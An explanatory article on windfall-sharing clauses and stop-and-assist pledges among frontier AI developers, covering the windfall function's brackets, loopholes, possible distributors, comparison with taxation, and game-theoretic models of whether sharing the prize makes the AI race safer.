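# Windfall-sharing and stop-and-assist pledges among frontier AI developers

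## What are these pledges, and why make them before the winner is known?

Windfall-sharing pledges and stop-and-assist pledges are promises by frontier AI developers about what they will do if one of them pulls decisively ahead of the others. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The pledges concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A company that owned such systems could sell almost any kind of labor, and its owners might end up with more money and power than any firm has ever had.

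A company that signs a windfall clause binds itself to give away a set share of any windfall profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) defines these as profits so large that no firm could earn them without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. A longer follow-up report by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggests a threshold of 1% of gross world product (GWP), the total economic output of all countries in a year. They found no company in history that had reached it; Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of GWP. In one of their examples, a company that earns 2% of GWP owes roughly a tenth of its profits under a sliding schedule called the windfall function. If GWP were $100 trillion, the company would earn $2 trillion and give away about $209 billion. The money would go to humanity at large, with special attention to people harmed by AI, such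 as those who lost their jobs to it.

A stop-and-assist pledge deals with the race to build AGI. The standard example is in OpenAI's Charter, where OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. Suppose a rival with a good safety record is a year or so from AGI and OpenAI is a little behind. Under the pledge, OpenAI would drop its own attempt and help the rival finish, presumably with researchers and computing power.

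A company that signs a windfall clause races to the end and gives away money if it wins, while a company that has promised to stop and assist drops out while it is behind but might still win. By the time a windfall clause pays out, the dangerous part of AGI development is probably over, so the clause can make that part safer only by changing what companies want beforehand. Stop-and-assist removes a competitor while the danger is still ahead. A windfall clause also doesn't settle who controls the technology. O'Keefe said in a 2019 talk presenting the proposal that the project concerned the benefits of AGI and left control aside.

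### The race

Both pledges respond to the worry that developers will race, because coming first may be worth a great deal and being careful takes time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways in which a company or country at the technological frontier could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. It could buy up scarce minerals and sites for power plants, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use its influence to shape regulation in its own favor. The paper also uses a toy calculation to show how a lead can widen even when two economies follow the same growth path. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio of their sizes stays constant, but it widens if growth keeps speeding up. If output grows as *e* raised to the power *t*², an economy that is one unit of time ahead is about 20 times larger than its rival at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2.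 Whether AI will produce growth of that kind is speculative, but believing it possible is enough to make a company want very badly to be first.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) write that a race would discourage safety research, delays to install and test control methods, and any control method that uses a lot of computing power or makes the system perform worse. A company that takes these precautions falls behind competitors that don't.

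Even a selfish competitor would usually spend something on safety. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, points out that a winner who destroys the world has won nothing, so racers will usually accept somewhat worse odds of winning in return for a prize worth having. But they will probably choose less safety than they would if they could all slow down together. The guide also includes an objection from Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who doubted that safety and capability can be separated so neatly. Customers may reward careful firms, and systems that work closely with people may need to be safe to be useful at all. If Brundage is right, the pledges address a smaller problem than their proponents suppose. At least one of the racers took the worry seriously, since OpenAI gives the prospect of a late-stage race "without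 time for adequate safety precautions" as its reason for the stop-and-assist pledge.

### Why early

An ex ante pledge is one that companies make before they know who will win. O'Keefe and colleagues want a windfall clause in force before any single firm has a serious prospect of a windfall, because while the outcome is open, a company deciding whether to sign has to consider both that it might win and have to pay, and that it might lose and be glad the winner had to. Once a clear leader emerges, that leader has little reason to think about losing.

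*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the United States and China. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, so they might agree in advance to share. Once one of them has superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), it no longer has that incentive. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that, for firms, the expected cost of a windfall-sharing clause rises as a windfall becomes more likely, which is why they call their project time-sensitive. They add that people negotiate better while circumstances are "calm" than when some parties are already much richer and the rest resentful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to share the concern about temptation. According to Euronews (2026), he wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things."

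This way of reasoning is older than the debate about AI. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi asked which society a person would choose given an equal chance of being anyone in it. *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) applied a similar idea to constitutions, treating them as rules that people agree on before they can predict how those rules will affect them. The usual name for the idea, the "veil of ignorance", comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in 1971 that people should choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own class, talents or place in society. Rawls's veil is a thought experiment, whereas AI companies really don't know who will win. But their ignorance is only partial, since some of them are plainly better placed than others, and it shrinks as the race goes on.

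### Two firms and a prize of 100

Suppose firms A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning. If the winner keeps everything, each firm's expected winnings are 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If they agree beforehand that the winner will give the loser 30, each firm's expected winnings are 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30, which is also 50. The size of the transfer doesn't change expected winnings, because each firm is as likely to pay it as to receive it.

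A risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about its average winnings, therefore gains nothing from the sharing itself. Any benefit to it must come from insurance or a safer race.

Insurance is valuable to anyone for whom the first million matters more than the hundredth. Suppose a cautious firm's satisfaction equals the square root of its winnings. Winning 100 gives it 10 units of satisfaction, so an even chance of winning 100 or nothing gives it 5 units on average, the same as a guaranteed 25. The firm would trade its gamble for any guaranteed sum above 25, and an even split guarantees it 50.

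A safer race helps even a firm that has no use for insurance. If there is a 20% chance that the race ends in a disaster that wipes out the prize, each firm's expected payoff is 40. If sharing makes both firms less desperate to win and cuts that risk to 10%, the expected payoff rises to 45. Sharing can have this effect, at least in theory. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* models the race formally and reports that when no clear leader has emerged, an early clause can often secure full safety and leave every firm better off.

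The situation is very different when the odds are 90 to 10 in A's favor. The table shows a firm's position at several odds, ignoring the possibility of disaster. The last column gives the smallest guaranteed sum the cautious firm would accept instead of its gamble.

| Firm's chance of winning | Expected winnings if the winner keeps all | Winnings under an even split | Smallest sure sum a cautious firm would accept |
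|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 50 | 1 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 50 | 81 |
| 100% | 100 | 50 | 100 |

An even split now lowers A's expected payoff from 90 to 50. The milder rule, under which the winner hands over 30, lowers it to 66. Making disaster less likely would not make the even split better for A. With a 20% risk of disaster, A expects 72 if the winner keeps everything. An even split would give A at most 50, even if the risk fell to zero.

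Both firms would still accept a guaranteed split of 85 for A and 15 for B, since B would settle for anything above 1 and a cautious A for anything above 81. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for something like this when they suggest that a firm with better prospects might commit to a smaller share. But the terms are now much better for A, and when its chance of winning reaches 100%, it would accept nothing less than the whole prize.

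The example makes the windfall clause look more attractive to firms than it would be, because it has the winner pay the loser, whereas a real clause sends the money to the public. If the 30 leaves both firms, each one's expectation at equal odds drops from 50 to 35, and the clause insures the public instead of the firms. The argument for paying the public is fairness. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but shares the risk that it goes catastrophically wrong, so she should also share the benefits if it goes well. That may be a good reason for a government to want the clause, but a firm will look for benefits to itself. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest goodwill, easier recruitment of researchers who care about such things, and a lower risk that governments will tax or seize its assets.

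The insurance argument is stronger for people and countries than for companies. Bostrom and colleagues base it on the fact that most actors value extra wealth less the more they have, and they think the same is probably true of power: most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. This premise could weaken even for individuals. *Superintelligence 28* suggests that future wealth might buy extra years of life instead of entertainments that nobody has time for, in which case people might go on wanting more of it. A company whose shareholders hold many other investments needs insurance much less, so the argument for firms depends mostly on the claim that sharing makes the race safer.

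The same arithmetic applies to stop-and-assist, with the roles reversed. At equal odds, a firm that promises to step aside if it falls behind gives up some chance of winning, but its rival's matching promise restores it. At 90 to 10, the firm that is behind gives up its remaining 10 percent chance, and the leader's chance rises to 100 percent. As the outcome becomes clear, the firm in second place therefore loses interest in stop-and-assist, just as the leader loses interest in a windfall clause. The second-place firm will feel the sacrifice most when it is close behind.

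### Promises that hold

All of this assumes that the winner pays. A credible commitment is a promise that others can expect a company to keep, because breaking it is impossible or would leave the company worse off than keeping it. A statement of intent leaves the company free to change its mind. O'Keefe made this distinction in the 2019 talk, describing the windfall clause as a commitment mechanism that would in theory legally bind its signatories, not an agreement in principle or a nice gesture. OpenAI's stop-and-assist pledge looks much more like a statement of intent, because the company announced it to the world at large and left the specifics to later case-by-case agreements.

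The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a company might want to limit its own options. Doing so can be an advantage in bargaining because it changes what others expect and therefore what they do. One of his examples is the legal right to be sued. A firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, since no one would have a reason to rely on its word.

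In the two-firm example, suppose B thinks there is only one chance in three that A would hand over the promised 30 if it won. The promise is then worth 10 to B, and B will slow down only as much as it would for 10. A therefore benefits from making the promise harder to break, because only then can it get much in return. Many worthwhile agreements fail because the parties can't make their promises credible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of biological weapons, which all the major countries would probably prefer that nobody developed, though a ban is very hard to verify and enforce. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* names another hurdle for AI firms besides credibility, which is that each firm must want to join regardless of who else has joined.

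### Where the proposals came from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed the common good principle, which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He wanted collaboration to begin early, while nobody knew who would gain most from it, but recognized the difficulty that few people yet thought the matter important. The *Windfall Clause* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, traces the idea of a windfall clause to the same page of the book, and O'Keefe described the later project as work in service of the principle. OpenAI published its Charter, with the stop-and-assist pledge, in 2018. In 2019 it adopted a profit cap, which limited its first investors to 100 times their investment and sent anything above that to its nonprofit. In *Planning for AGI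 and beyond* (2023), OpenAI presented the two measures as parts of one design. The pledge was meant to let it assist others instead of racing them late in AGI development, and the cap was meant to remove any incentive to chase unlimited value by deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The full Windfall Clause report followed in 2020, with OpenAI among its funders. In April 2026, Euronews reported that OpenAI's new statement of principles leaves out the promise to step aside.

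## How would a windfall clause work?

A windfall clause is a contract between a signatory and a distributor. The signatory is a firm that builds or uses AI capable of earning a windfall, or is trying to. The distributor receives the money and either spends it or passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues allow that a signatory could be a university or even a country, but they write mostly about private companies, which lead the field.

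Each year the signatory reports its profits before income tax, including those of its subsidiaries. The parties divide this figure by GWP, using an estimate from an agreed body such as the World Bank. The windfall function converts the resulting percentage into the amount the signatory pays the distributor. In O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative version, a company owes nothing until its profits reach 0.1% of GWP, very little between 0.1% and 1%, and large sums only above the 1% windfall threshold.

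### The windfall function

The function works like income tax brackets. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a company that moves up a bracket pays the higher rate just on the excess. The dollar figures below use the World Bank's estimate of GWP in 2025, $118.35 trillion, from *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service.

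| Annual profits as a share of GWP | In dollars, at 2025 GWP | Rate on profits inside the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $118 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11.8 trillion | 50% |

Under these rates, a company with profits equal to 2% of GWP owes nothing on the first 0.1%. It owes 1% on the next 0.9%, or 0.009% of GWP, and 20% on the remaining 1%, or 0.2% of GWP. The total is 0.209% of GWP, or 10.45% of the company's profits. In 2025 such a company would have earned $2.37 trillion and paid $247 billion. For any company that earns *p* percent of GWP, where *p* is between 1 and 10, the payment as a percentage of GWP is 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1).

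O'Keefe and colleagues also work through an example set in 2060, using 2010 dollars and an OECD forecast of $268 trillion for gross world product. A company that makes a profit of $5 trillion that year would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion) and 20% on the last $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, which is a little under a tenth of its profits and more than all Americans gave to charity in 2018.

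The 1% rate is roughly the share of pre-tax earnings that a typical large American company in the Fortune 500 already gives to charity. The 20% rate is just below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, so a company paying it would in effect pay corporate tax twice. The 50% bracket is close to hypothetical, because even with a generous profit margin of 20%, a company would need sales equal to half of GWP to reach it.

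### Six requirements

O'Keefe and colleagues offer these brackets as a proof of concept and expect a real clause to use different ones. They care more about six properties that any windfall function should have.

Transparency means that outsiders can easily tell whether a company has paid what it owes. This avoids expensive disputes, lets the company take credit for paying, and makes a court more likely to enforce the contract. Scale-sensitivity means that the payment depends on the size of the world economy. A trillion-dollar profit would be extraordinary now but might be unremarkable if AI had multiplied world output by ten. A clause with thresholds fixed in dollars would then charge companies that had no windfall. Adequacy means that the payments are large enough to substantially relieve the unemployment and inequality that the clause is meant to address.

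The small payments due on profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product meet a requirement that O'Keefe and colleagues call pre-windfall commitment. The company gets used to paying, and the distributor has to set up its procedures while there is too little money at stake to fight over. A company that has paid small sums for years will also find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

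Incentive alignment means that a company always keeps more money when it earns more. Suppose a clause instead took 10% of all profits once they reached 1% of GWP. In 2025, a company just below that line would have lost $118 billion by earning one more dollar, so it would have had a reason to spend money on unnecessary buildings to keep its profits down. Under the brackets, a company that crosses the line gives up 20 cents of each extra dollar.

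The last requirement, competitiveness, means that signing should not cause a company to lose to rivals that haven't signed, or force it to cut its investment too far. O'Keefe and colleagues think their brackets meet this requirement reasonably well because the high rates apply only to a company that earns more than 1% of GWP, which has presumably beaten its competitors already. This is their least convincing assessment, because a company needs investors long before it has a windfall, and those investors will consider the profits it might later have to give away.

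### What companies would owe today

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm above the first threshold, with profits of about 0.13% of GWP in 2018. Their figures for Aramco and Apple are after tax, but the clause counts profits before tax, so both companies' shares under the clause were higher. At least two technology companies have now also passed the threshold.

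Alphabet, which owns the frontier developer Google DeepMind, had a net income of $132.2 billion in 2025, according to the business news site Verdict. Its pre-tax profits were higher, since net income is what remains after tax. Nvidia, which sells the chips on which many AI companies train their models, had an operating income of $130.4 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Operating income is close to pre-tax profit. Nvidia then reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the three months to October 2026, which would be $310 billion over a full year at that rate. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects a GWP of $126.3 trillion for 2026.

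| Company and period | Profits | Share of GWP | Top rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | At least $132.2 billion | 0.11% | 1% | At least $138 million |
| Nvidia, year to January 2026 | About $130.4 billion | 0.11% | 1% | About $120 million |
| Nvidia, latest quarter times four | About $310 billion | 0.25% | 1% | About $1.8 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Far below $118 billion | Below 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |

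If Alphabet and Nvidia had signed, the rehearsal would therefore have begun, though with tiny sums. Alphabet would owe about a tenth of one percent of its profits. Nvidia's profits would have to reach about four times their current annual rate to equal 1% of gross world product. Its operating income more than doubled over the past year, and two more years of such growth would be enough, although very few companies of its size could sustain it.

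A company deciding whether to sign needs to know the expected cost, which is the eventual payment weighted by its probability and discounted for the wait. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060 and then owing $488.12 billion every year forever. They discount at 10% a year, roughly what internet software firms pay to raise capital. At that rate, the payments are worth about $65 billion in 2019, so a 1% chance of owing them has an expected cost of $649 million. By comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year.

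Their formula takes 10% off for each year of waiting. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.08 billion, which makes little difference to the argument. The assumptions about probability and timing matter far more. If a company gives itself a 10% chance of reaching the same profits in ten years, the original formula gives an expected cost of about $170 billion. The claim that signing is cheap was plausible for most AI companies in 2019, but a company that believes it is close to AGI could not accept it.

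### Keeping profits below the line

A company's obligation under the clause depends on its profit figure, which the company has some freedom to decide. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova considers the original clause probably insufficient because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits, and can put off reaching a threshold indefinitely. She is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which is named after one of the distribution systems in the 2020 report.

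The simplest way to evade the clause would be to book the windfall in a sister company that never signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and counting the combined profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide. This would also stop a parent from splitting a windfall among subsidiaries that each stay below the threshold. They admit that other loopholes probably remain.

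A signatory might instead sell its AI to a company outside the agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price is itself profit, so the clause would take its share of that too. This works if the AI sells for its full value, and shareholders would normally lose by accepting less. But if the same people own both companies, they lose nothing by setting a low price, because they gain as buyers what they give up as sellers. The contract would have to cover companies with common owners as well as subsidiaries.

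Reinvestment is a harder problem because it is usually legitimate. Suppose a company was on course to make $3 trillion in profit in 2025 and would have owed $374 billion. It then spends $1.9 trillion on research for its next AI system, and accounting rules let it deduct the whole cost at once. Its profits fall to $1.1 trillion and its payment to less than $10 billion. The company now has a better system and probably larger profits to come, and it can do the same again next year.

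The requirement of incentive alignment does not help much here. It discourages waste, because a company in the 20% bracket that throws away a dollar reduces its payment by only 20 cents. But a company that wanted to spend the dollar anyway gets a 20-cent discount. O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) want signatories to be able to reinvest prudently without penalty, and they leave the accounting rules to later work. Those rules would have to set how long a company may keep investing before the public receives anything. That limit is perhaps the most important number in the contract, and they don't suggest one.

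A company's owners could become extremely rich even if it reports no profit, because investors will pay more for shares in a company they expect to earn a great deal later. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore find it promising to base the function on market capitalization, the total value of a company's shares. Managers can't easily push that figure down without upsetting shareholders. But a company might then owe billions in a year when it made a loss.

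Paying in shares would avoid this. A company with 900 million shares could promise to issue 100 million new ones to a nonprofit if its profits or market capitalization passed a certain level. The nonprofit would own a tenth of the company and receive a tenth of all later dividends, however long the company waited to pay them. The company could give the nonprofit, in advance, bonds that turn into shares only when a windfall arrives. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the shares nonvoting, partly for legal reasons, so the public would get money but no control. Yelizarova agrees that a stake is harder to evade than a promise to share profits, but points out that somebody has to secure it early, while it is still unclear which companies will be worth owning.

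A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies now and hold them on everyone's behalf. O'Keefe and colleagues see advantages in this, since companies would get used to the arrangement from the start and people could have a vote as well as a dividend. But buying the shares would be extremely expensive. Boards can also use "poison pills", measures that make it ruinous for an unwelcome buyer to acquire more than a set stake, often as low as 10% to 15%. The voting structure of some companies, including Alphabet, would prevent outside buyers from gaining much influence at any price.

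### Many winners

A windfall clause is most useful if one company earns most of the money, which may not happen. Yelizarova expects the gains to spread across AI developers, cloud providers, chipmakers and the companies that quietly use AI to replace their workers. So far, profits have grown most strikingly at the chipmaker Nvidia, which is not the kind of company O'Keefe and colleagues mainly had in mind.

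The amount owed depends heavily on how profits are divided among companies. A single company earning 4.5% of gross world product (GWP) would owe $839 billion at 2025 GWP. Five companies earning 0.9% each would have the same combined profits, but none would reach the 20% bracket, and together they would owe $47 billion, which is 94% less, without evading anything.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause is a tool for a narrow set of unlikely futures and that other futures need other tools. The low payment from a divided industry is partly defensible, because five competing companies are less dangerous than one that dominates the world economy, and competition would pass more of the gains on to customers. But workers who lose their jobs to AI are no better off when five companies are responsible instead of one. Lower thresholds would raise more money from a divided industry, but they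 would also raise the expected cost of signing, which must stay low if companies are to sign voluntarily.

A broader clause could include companies that use AI. The 2020 definition of a signatory already allows this, but each company would still have to agree. Yelizarova considers having AI developers withhold their best systems from any company that automates away much of its workforce unless it pays into a global fund. She doubts that the arrangement would last, since every developer would be tempted to drop the condition to win customers.

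### Rivals that don't sign

Investors choosing between two otherwise equal AI companies would prefer the one that keeps all of its windfall. A company that signed the clause would therefore find it harder to raise money, and might lose the race to a less public-spirited competitor. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern.

O'Keefe and colleagues' best answer is again to pay in shares instead of cash. The signatory could sell new investors preferred shares, which have first claim on windfall profits, while the distributor holds ordinary shares and is paid after them. New investors would then lose little or nothing to the clause, and the company could raise money on nearly the same terms as its rivals. The cost would fall on existing shareholders and on the public, whose share shrinks each time the company raises more capital. That reduction could be large, because frontier developers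 raise a great deal of capital. O'Keefe and colleagues write that if the clause can't avoid creating perverse incentives, it may not be worth pursuing.

They worry less about a general loss of innovation. Windfall profits are so unlikely for any one firm that they make up only a small part of its present value, and even in the top bracket a company keeps half of each extra dollar. They add that some loss of innovation might be acceptable when the public bears many of the risks. The first point weakens as a windfall becomes more likely.

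### Who would get the money

O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributor to spend money effectively and accountably, have some claim to speak for the people it serves, and be acceptable to the companies that pay. They sketch three systems, each of which favors some of these aims over others.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to find and fund the projects that do the most good per dollar. Because it would be an obvious target for corruption, its managers would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own countries. The fund might also limit how much a single country could receive. It could give an outside party a contractual right to sue managers who misused the money, since the state officials who normally supervise American charities have little incentive to sue.

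The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. Its trustees could pay out the money or invest it for later generations, and the beneficiaries could hold them to account under ordinary trust law. To guard against seizure by a government, there could be several trusts in different countries, with a way to cut off any that were seized.

The AI for Good Fund would pay for "pods", teams that apply AI to problems in areas such as health, the environment and infrastructure, guided by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. A board of governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives would decide which pods to create and which to close. Companies would probably like this system best because it advertises their technology, but there is an obvious risk that the money will flow back to them as fees. O'Keefe and colleagues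 would let a company pay part of what it owes in services, but only services that a pod has requested.

The Windfall Trust is the easiest of the three to explain and to defend as fair, but it would pay each person little. A company earning 2% of GWP in 2025 would have owed $247 billion, or about $30 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. By comparison, the Alaskan oil dividend that Yelizarova describes typically pays each resident $1,000 to $2,000 a year. Under the 2020 brackets, a single company would have to earn about a fifth of GWP to pay everyone on Earth $1,000.

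If the trust paid only the poorest billion people, each would receive $247, which would matter a great deal to many of them. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a recorded talk by Yelizarova, presents a similar plan to start with the poorest and raise a worldwide income floor over time. But cash may not be the best use of the money. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a finding by the charity evaluator GiveWell that some health programs, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash grants.

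### Why not a tax?

Governments can already tax large profits, whether or not companies agree. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation is often more legitimate than a windfall clause, because voters have some control over it, and that companies may be more likely to comply with it. They do not want the clause to replace taxes.

They also give several reasons for wanting a clause. It needs the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority. It would exist before the windfall, whereas a government that waited until afterward would have to tax one of the richest organizations in history over the objections of its lobbyists. Companies may also prefer a donation to a tax because it earns them goodwill. One precedent is Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits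 became a political liability. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

The strongest reason to prefer a windfall clause to a tax is that the clause could send money to any country. A tax on an American company mostly benefits Americans, and most countries have no frontier developer to tax. A government could give away the proceeds of a tax on AI, but governments seldom spend on that scale abroad. A tax is probably the better way to help displaced workers in the United States, but no national tax is likely to match a windfall clause as a way to give everyone a share.

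A windfall clause would also have to fit with taxes on the same profits. A company with a windfall could owe 21 cents in US federal tax and 20 cents under the clause on the same extra dollar. Deductions would offset only part of this. Under the US rules that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, a company can deduct donations up to 10% of its taxable income, and the clause would already require slightly more than that when profits reach 2% of gross world product. They tentatively suggest that a well-designed global tax should replace the clause, but a poorly designed national one should not. Because no one can write that distinction into a contract in advance, a signatory would ask an independent international body to judge the tax once it existed.

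Later proponents of the idea have moved toward governments. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the Trust's aim as a global safety net open to everyone. Yelizarova's proposal for a global dividend keeps that aim but treats the voluntary clause as only one possible source of money, along with public stakes in companies and taxes on capital income or on the productivity gains from AI. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Trust as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments and societies for the economic effects of AI. The Trust has also published a collection of policy options, and its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* says that few policymakers are yet developing specific responses.

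The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, has also considered such policies. Its *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists "windfall or excess-returns mechanisms" among the ideas worth studying and piloting, along with public wealth funds and a shift of taxes from labor to capital. It suggests that rates might depend on measures such as extraordinary returns or a fall in labor's share of income. Such a tax could use the windfall function's brackets almost unchanged, and it would apply equally to companies that had never signed a windfall clause.

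## Would sharing the prize make the race safer?

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the windfall clause mainly to spread wealth fairly. Most of the evidence on whether it would also make the race safer comes from mathematical models. In the model that most of this work builds on, sharing the prize makes the race safer, but only if the pledge is large and the competitors care about the causes that receive the money.

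### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which measures how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

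Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 no matter who causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.25, and enmity is 0.5. The leader would like to choose full safety, but the follower could then win with a safety level just below 0.75. That would give the follower a payoff of almost 0.75, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader win. So the follower cuts its precautions, the leader cuts its own to stay ahead, and this repeats until the leader's safety reaches 0.5. To overtake the leader at that point, the follower would have to lower its safety to 0.25, for an expected payoff of 0.25. Letting the leader win is worth the same (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25),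 so the follower has no reason to cut further.

In general, a follower can overtake a leader with safety *s* only by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ, where Δ is the size of the lead. The follower holds back if *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently if *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. In equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing course alone, the leader's safety is therefore Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. The leader always wins in this version of the model, but a close follower forces it to accept less safety.

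### Adding a windfall clause

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack, adds to this race a pledge by every firm to donate a share τ (tau) of the prize if it wins. The firms' donation enmity, *d*, measures how they feel about money going to the causes named in the clause, on the same scale as before. If *d* is 0.4, a firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents.

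Without sharing, a safe win is worth 1. With sharing, the winner keeps 1 − τ and values the donated part at τ(1 − *d*), for a total of 1 − τ*d*. A firm that loses to a safe winner gets (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) from the part the winner keeps and τ(1 − *d*) from the donation. The donation is worth the same to a firm whether it wins or loses, so it cancels out of the difference between the two outcomes, which falls from *e* to (1 − τ)*e*.

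A follower deciding whether to gamble compares this difference with the value of winning, because a disaster would cost it everything. Dividing one by the other gives the effective enmity:

effective enmity = (1 − τ)*e* / (1 − τ*d*)

The leader's safety is now Δ divided by the effective enmity. When *d* is below 1, a larger pledge lowers the effective enmity, so the follower has less reason to sacrifice safety to catch up, and the leader can take more precautions.

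If *d* is 1, the two factors cancel and safety doesn't change. A firm that gets no satisfaction from the donation has a smaller prize to win but proportionally less to lose in a disaster, so it takes as much risk as before.

### When firms know who is ahead

Bova and colleagues call a clause "late" if firms sign it after learning each other's capabilities but before anyone has won. The table applies their formulas to the race above, with a lead of 0.25, enmity of 0.5 and donation enmity of 0.4.

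| Share of prize pledged | Effective enmity | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 62.5% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does best with a pledge of 62.5%, the smallest that brings full safety. Although it gives away more than half the prize, its payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 because it no longer has to run a 50% risk of disaster to stay ahead. A larger pledge would reduce the leader's payoff without improving safety. The follower would prefer a pledge of 100%, so the two would still have reason to bargain over its size.

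A leader can gain from some late clause as long as donation enmity is below 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the leader's safety without a clause. In this example the limit is two thirds. A closer race lowers *s*, which raises the limit.

A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without the pledge only loses by signing it. If its lead were 0.6, its safety and payoff would both already be 1, and the 62.5% pledge would cut its payoff to 0.75.

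### When nobody knows who is ahead

Firms sign an early clause before they know anyone's capability. The model treats each capability as a random draw between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, differences in skill and resources matter more than cutting corners. For *n* firms that will learn each other's capabilities once the race begins, and with μ at least as large as *e*, the average risk of disaster is

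1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)^(*n* + 1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*)

With two firms, μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, this comes to 1 − 1.333 + 0.5625, or about 23%. The leader is fully safe when its lead is 0.5 or more, which happens in 56% of cases, so all of the risk comes from closer races.

Each firm has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff without a clause is 0.771 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.578. If both firms pledge the whole prize, neither gains by beating the other, the risk falls to zero, and each gets 1 − *d*, where *d* is donation enmity. Both are better off than without a clause if *d* is below about 0.42.

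Smaller pledges do much less, as the same formulas show for a donation enmity of 0.4.

| Share of prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.9% | 0.578 |
| 10% | 21.6% | 0.576 |
| 50% | 14.8% | 0.575 |
| 80% | 7.2% | 0.585 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.600 |

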